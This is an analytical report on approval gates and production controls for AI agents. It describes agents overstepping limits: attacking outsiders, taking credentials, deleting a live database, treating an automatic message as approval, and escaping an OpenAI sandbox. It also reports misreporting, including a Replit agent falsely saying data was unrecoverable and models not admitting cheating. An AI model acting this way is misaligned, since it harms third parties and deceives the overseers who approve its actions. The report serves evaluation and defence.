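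Some coverage reports that Anthropic doesn't regard auto mode as a security boundary, and the company's own pages support this in different words. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. The March article says it's "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". When Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August, it still advised users to review high-stakes production changes themselves. OpenAI likewise warns that Auto-review isn't a security guarantee, and the company's testers found ways to mislead it.

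### Whether a model's decision counts as human approval

A model's decision doesn't satisfy a clause that requires human approval, however accurate the model is, because the model isn't on the company's list of approvers. A looser phrase such as "human oversight" is harder to interpret, because a person who sets the model's review policy, watches its decisions and can stop the agent might count as overseeing the agent. The company should avoid that phrase in a rule about individual commands.

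Auto mode also conflicts with the ban on self-approval. The classifier checks the user's messages for permission, and the user is normally the engineer who started the task. If that engineer clearly asks for a production change, the classifier may treat the request as authorisation. Forcing a prompt doesn't help, because it goes to the same engineer. The company therefore needs a separate production gate, and the gate's log should show whether a person or a model accepted each request.

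The reason to keep the engineer's approval step is that engineers know things the model doesn't, such as which disk holds the only copy of a customer's files, and have time to look. In the experiment, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and a model caught 89%. If the company's engineers performed like those testers, their approval would be nearly worthless. Adding it behind auto mode would raise the combined rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

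The company could let a model approve routine work in the test account. In production, the model could serve as an extra check before the engineer's review. To limit automation bias, the engineer should decide without knowing that the model has already passed the command.

### What a reviewer can measure

The company's logs can supply three of these measures, and the fourth needs a deliberate test.

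| Measure | Warning sign | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | An engineer accepted every request all year | A well-behaved agent gives people little to refuse |
| Time per decision | An engineer accepted long commands within two seconds | A slow answer may mean that the engineer was at lunch |
| Requests per approver | One engineer answered 60 in an afternoon | An engineer with few requests may still not understand them |
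| Seeded requests refused | Engineers accepted commands that were faulty on purpose | Engineers may learn to recognise the tests |

The acceptance rate is the easiest figure to get and probably the least informative. Claude Code users accept 97% of requests, and Codex's automatic reviewer accepts about 99%. Yet that reviewer stopped around 90% of bad actions in several tests, while Anthropic's human testers stopped 13.6%. The tests differed, but no one could have predicted such a gap from the acceptance rates alone.

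The time a reviewer takes is slightly better evidence of review, since nobody can read a long script in two seconds. But taking longer doesn't always lead to better decisions. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the people who read the chronological log took the longest and still approved more unsafe requests than those who saw the consequence.

The number of requests shows whether fatigue is likely. The company's 388 approvals a year come to fewer than eight a week, so the production gate alone shouldn't cause it. But the same engineers may answer hundreds of prompts from their own agents and bring a habit of careless approval to the production gate, so a reviewer should count those prompts too.

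Seeded requests come closest to measuring whether approvers review what they approve. The company could copy Anthropic's method and change only the text the approver sees, so that approving a seeded request runs nothing dangerous. It should tell engineers that tests happen but not when. The Mondaq commentary also recommends random checks that people can't anticipate. The seeded requests should include subtle faults, such as a command that names the right backup but cuts its retention to 7 days.

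A good result can also mislead. If engineers refuse 18 of 20 seeded requests, the observed rate is 90%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. An engineer who refuses everything would score 100%, so the reviewer also has to check how many legitimate requests were refused. And a high score on one test is weak evidence of how well an engineer will review requests on a third consecutive night on call.

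### The study that would settle it

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares user-written rules, human approval of each action, and automated review. It records how much required work gets done, how much overreach each method blocks, how many prompts people see, and how long they spend on them. These are the right things to measure, but the agent is simulated.

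In a better test, researchers would randomly assign real requests at work for review by a person with a plain prompt, a person with a fuller prompt, a model, or a model followed by a person. They would add rare faults chosen by people with no stake in any product, include legitimate requests in the results, and publish the analysis plan beforehand.

Such a trial would need about 460 unsafe requests per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between the last two prompts in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, which had 120 per group. If one request in 200 were a seeded fault, each group would need about 92,000 requests in total, or more than two centuries of the company's production approvals. Anthropic and OpenAI handle enough prompts for outsiders to run the trial much sooner, if the companies let them.

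## How far agents' behaviour departs from the written rules

The company's production rule can fail even if engineers read every command before approving it. If the agent deletes a disk it shouldn't have touched, the company needs to know whether it had a rule against that, whether anyone turned the rule into a setting, and whether the setting covered the account the agent was using. Each of these failures needs a different fix. For example, rewording the policy won't stop the agent from using an old key that bypasses the approval gate.

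It helps to sort failures into five kinds, because a reviewer can look for each of them in advance.

| Kind of failure | How it could happen at the company | What would show it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| No rule existed | The policy covers deletions but not uploads, and the agent sends customer files to a supplier | A comparison of the policy with everything the agent's permissions allow |
| Someone wrote a rule, but nobody configured it | The policy requires a second engineer, but nobody has installed the gate | A harmless production change attempted without approval |
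| Someone configured the rule for the wrong identity or environment | The gate covers the agent's own account, but the agent is running under an engineer's | A list of every identity that can change production |
| Someone approved without reviewing | A tired engineer accepts a command that deletes the only backup | Deliberately faulty requests |
| The agent disregarded an instruction that nothing enforced | A file tells the model to ask first, and it doesn't | Trials in which obeying the instruction stops the agent from finishing |

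The kinds can overlap. If managers believe a sentence describes a setting but the agent receives it only as advice, that sentence is both an unconfigured rule and an unenforced instruction.

### A rule that left out the internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

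The agents' task prompt named the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope, according to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions. AISI had also turned on internet access so that the agents could download tools, but it didn't tell them what else they could or couldn't use it for, because it hadn't thought models trained to behave well would need such an instruction. AISI admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

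A reviewer could have found the gap by comparing the list of permitted targets with the network settings. The agents could reach the whole internet, and no rule gave a purpose for that access. The company could check its backup agent the same way, by looking for the clause that covers each permission.

The maintainer examined the code and rejected it, so human review worked here. AISI doesn't find this very reassuring, because in several of the cases only a person's alertness prevented a worse outcome.

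### A setting that nobody checked

Anthropic had its models attempt similar exercises on machines belonging to Irregular, an outside testing company. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines did have access.

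Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had got into the real systems of three organisations. In four of those runs, Claude took credentials from one organisation and reached a database with several hundred rows of its production data. In another, Claude published a harmful software package, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

Someone wrote this rule but nobody configured the system to enforce it, and the agent read it as a fact about its surroundings. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, so it took the real systems it found for part of the exercise. The false statement may therefore have done more harm than saying nothing would have. The company could make the same mistake by telling its agent that it is working in the test account when the machine also holds a production key.

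Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. That description fits how each incident began better than how it continued. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison of models.

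Someone could probably have found the problem before the first run by trying to open an outside web page from one of the machines. Anthropic itself lists checks of internet access, live monitoring and closer reading of the logs. Nobody caught the earliest incident, in April, for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

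AISI made a milder error of this kind later in 2026. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that, because of a misconfiguration, two models started further inside a simulated network than the researchers intended. The models had no internet access, so they could not reach outsiders.

### The disputed outage at Amazon

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about the cause of an AWS outage in December 2025. The newspaper reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes on its own, which led to a 13-hour interruption. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent had operator-level permissions and Amazon did not require peer review. The newspaper relied on four unnamed people, and AWS never published its internal report on the cause, according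 to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

Amazon blames user error, in the form of a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that an identity can take on). It says the outage affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that any developer tool or a manual change could have caused the same problem. An AWS spokesperson said in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. But Amazon's statement in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* said the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

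Amazon's account and the newspaper's can both be true. Amazon says someone had set the permissions wrongly for that identity, while the newspaper says a rule about second approvers was missing. Amazon lists mandatory peer review for production access among the safeguards it added afterwards, so it apparently had no such requirement for this access before. Fixing either problem might have prevented the outage.

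Amazon is right that an overly broad role is dangerous whoever uses it, but that doesn't settle whether an engineer working by hand would have chosen to delete the system. The Decoder reports that Amazon had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To check this, an outsider would need to know how many production changes agents and people each made, and how many of each went wrong.

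A reviewer could have found the excess permissions by listing what the role allowed and asking the engineer's manager which of those permissions the job required. The reviewer could also have made a harmless change through Kiro to see whether a colleague had to approve it.

The two sides also disagree about a second outage. Amazon calls the claim that another event affected AWS "entirely false", but The Decoder reports that Amazon said the second incident didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service. Something smaller may therefore have happened elsewhere.

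### A freeze that existed only in words

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. The project was under a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent changes to production. The agent still deleted the live database, erasing data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. It also ignored a directive to show all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025).

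Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating development and production databases, and Tom's Hardware reports that it also promised to enforce the freeze. The agent was working in development but could change production data, and the repairs suggest that the freeze was only an instruction to the model.

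A reviewer could probably have found this with either of two simple checks: looking up whether the agent's database account had permission to write to production, or declaring a freeze on a copy of the project and asking the agent for a harmless change to see whether it refused.

The agent's account was unreliable. It told Lemkin that nobody could restore the database, but he later found that the restore worked, as his posts in LatestLY show. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but this is a plausible sentence for a language model to produce and poor evidence of why it deleted the database. Most of the public detail comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, although Masad confirmed the deletion.

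### When the agent gets past the barrier

None of the five kinds covers an incident described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In an internal test, OpenAI told a model built for long tasks to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The task came from a public competition whose instructions told participants to submit results on GitHub, where developers share code. OpenAI had set up a sandbox meant to block outside access, but the model spent an hour finding a way past it and then posted the results on GitHub.

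OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the idea. Six later record-setting entries cite it.

In this case, OpenAI had given the agent a rule and configured a barrier for the right environment, but the barrier failed. This is a sixth kind of failure, and the Hugging Face break-in is another example of it. The case also involved two contradictory instructions. A company that tells its agent to keep results private should check whether other documents the agent will read contain instructions to publish them.

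Earlier models gave up on the submission, so a test with one of them would have suggested that the weak sandbox worked. The company should repeat its sandbox tests when it adopts a new model, and let the model keep trying in each test for as long as it could during real work.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added monitoring that follows a whole session and can stop it. When it replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the remaining misses to be of low severity. In one of these, the model's commands had stopped responding, so it issued another that would have ended every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out first. A company might consider this more serious if its backup were running on the same machine. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks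 after it restored access, but it did not say how many sessions or failures there were.

None of these cases clearly involves a person who approved a harmful action without reading it. Such approvals may not be rare, though, since a log seldom shows whether the approver read the command.

### How often tested agents leave their scope

In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time in its cyber evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). By cheating, AISI means that a model pursues its goal through a step that the rules forbid or that falls outside the task's scope.

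AISI then built a simulation to look for the behaviour it had seen in the 122 runs. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes its 100 scenarios, in which an agent faces a difficult hacking exercise, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to be on by accident. AISI ran each scenario five times. Another model generated the responses to the agent's tool calls, so the agent could not reach any real systems.

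Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the exact rates from the simulation.

| AISI's test | Model | What AISI counted | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber evaluations | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts to cheat | 12.6% |
| Cyber evaluations | Claude Mythos Preview | Attempts to cheat | 7.8% |
| 122 runs with live internet | Mythos 5 | Unsanctioned actions against outsiders | 9 of 43 (21%) |
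| 122 runs with live internet | GPT-5.6 Sol | Unsanctioned actions against outsiders | 1 of 35 (3%) |
| 122 runs with live internet | Five other models | Unsanctioned actions against outsiders | 0 of 44 |
| Simulation | GPT-6 Astra | Attacks on outside software projects | 29.2% |
| Simulation | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks on outside software projects | 6.3% |
| Simulation | GPT-5.5 (fewer scenarios) | Attacks on outside software projects | 0% |

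A company shouldn't expect these rates from an agent that repairs backups. In the live runs and the simulation, AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block hacking, and had told the agents to attack something, so breaking into systems was already part of the job. The exercises were hard, and in some of the live runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without exceeding its scope.

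The live runs weren't independent of one another, either. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the nine Mythos 5 runs don't represent nine separate decisions to exceed the scope.

Souly and colleagues think Astra may also have carried out some of the attacks because it noticed signs of a simulation, though they still find the behaviour concerning. But some runs reached their limit before the model could go further, so longer runs might have produced a higher rate. The 29.2% also leaves out runs in which Astra only did something less serious outside its scope, such as creating a fake identity.

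OpenAI's own test ranks its two models in the opposite order. OpenAI measured how often each model went beyond its assigned target when facing a difficult or impossible task. Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that OpenAI tested Sol without its production safeguards. Astra therefore looks far safer than Sol in one test and far more dangerous in another, though both tests concern staying within scope.

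OpenAI developed its test after the Hugging Face incident, and a model that avoids one kind of trap may still fall into another. In a change to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that a test with no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions in realistic office tasks. These tasks are closer to the company's work than a hacking exercise is, but OpenAI was testing its own product.

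### How much a clearer rule helps

AISI's normal instructions to Astra listed the networks in scope but did not expressly exclude the internet. In a variant of the test, the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." They ran this variant on the 10 scenarios in which Astra had attacked most often, and attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Help Net Security's headline, that Astra attacked "despite being told not to", therefore fits only the variant.

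That is a large effect for one sentence, the written equivalent of a policy engine's default denial, and it supports the view that the wording of a rule matters. But 4 of 49 runs is still 8%, and with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

A second AISI study suggests that a prohibition works better than a description of the danger. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the moment just before Mythos 5's attack on the software maintainer. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model reads when a session grows too long, adding that the maintainer was a real person and that the internet was real. Then they let the model continue in a simulation.

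Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples. An instruction in a user's request might work better than one in a summary. Still, "do not delete backups" is fairly clearly a better instruction for the company to use than "these backups are important".

Mythos 5 also gave correct answers that didn't match its conduct. With enough additions to the summary, it usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked just as often when it resumed the task. Six of the seven models in the experiment frequently attacked in situations where they had said an attack would cause harm. The size of this gap between answers and conduct depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found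 clear evidence of the gap in three models.

The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did better, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was being tested. If so, its test results could make its behaviour in real work look better than it is.

Auditors don't rely on inquiry alone when they assess people, and they have at least as much reason not to when they assess agents. Asking the company's agent whether it would wait for approval shows whether it understands the rule, not whether it will wait. Asking afterwards what it did isn't much better, since Axios reports that AISI's models often failed to admit that they had cheated.

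Agents can also ask for permission and then mistake an automatic message for approval. In the 10 scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. Nobody was there to answer, so the harness sent its standard message telling the agent to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs, Astra treated this message as permission, sometimes after noting that it was probably automatic. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The company should make sure that no automatic message from its harness could pass for an approval.

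A benchmark for rule-following has to give agents tasks and measure what they do, because their answers to questions are a poor guide to their behaviour. AISI's and OpenAI's tests do this for a single rule, which is to stay within the scope of a hacking exercise. The company's policy contains many more rules, and an agent that keeps to the right account might still use an expired approval.

A more useful benchmark for the company would supply a full operating policy and ordinary maintenance tasks, then count breaches of each clause with and without software enforcement. The difference would show how many breaches the software prevents. The benchmark would also need many trials. If the agent broke the production rule in only 1 of every 1,000 changes, the company's 400 changes a year would give it about a 33% chance of at least one breach, but a test with 400 trials would record no breaches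 about two times in three.

Surveys could measure a different gap, between companies' written policies and their actual settings. But security managers' yes/no answers about whether the two match are the weakest kind of audit evidence, and a survey firm that sells enforcement software benefits from finding a large gap. A better survey would compare the written rules of a random sample of companies with their exported settings.

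### What the cases cannot show

The public hears about a failure only if someone notices it and discloses it. Lemkin posted about his database on social media, unnamed people told the press about Amazon's outage, and the AI companies and AISI chose to publish their incidents. If AWS refuses an agent's request to delete a production disk, the refusal is unlikely to be reported. The cases therefore can't show how often controls work or which kind of failure is most common. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, similarly says that OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures in July, which came nine days apart, don't establish an industry pattern.

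Anthropic's review at least gives the number of runs it searched. Claude got into someone else's systems in 6 of the 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI's rate of 10 in 122 is nearly 2,000 times higher, but it includes failed attempts, which Anthropic's does not, and the two organisations gave agents different tasks. Neither figure is much use to a company that runs its agents under other conditions.

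Existing incident databases don't fill the gap. The AI Incident Database lists the Replit deletion as incident 1152 and links five reports to it, but all five describe the same event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also monitors AI incidents. The AI-generated summary in its *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) mentions the misconfigured environments but omits that the prompt had told Claude it had no internet access, so a reader can't tell that the prompt didn't match the environment.

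Press coverage can give even less detail. According to Help Net Security, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. The article doesn't include the agent's instructions or permissions, so readers can't tell from it whether a rule was missing, misconfigured or ignored.

A useful incident report would include the text of the rule, where, if anywhere, software enforced it, the identity and credential the agent used, and who approved the action. It would also describe the harm, the control that eventually stopped the agent, and how many similar tasks the organisation's agents had performed without trouble. Reports should also cover near-misses, as the FCA official suggested for financial firms, because they are the main record of controls that worked.

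With a few hundred such reports, researchers could find out which kinds of failure recur and whether agents break enforced rules less often than unenforced ones. They could also test Amazon's claim that AI tools cause no more mistakes than people do, if companies reported both kinds of mistake in the same way.

Reporting would still miss undetected intrusions, like those at the organisations Claude got into. It would also make careful companies look worse, because a company that checks every production change for an approval will find the 12 that had none, while one that keeps no logs will find nothing to report.
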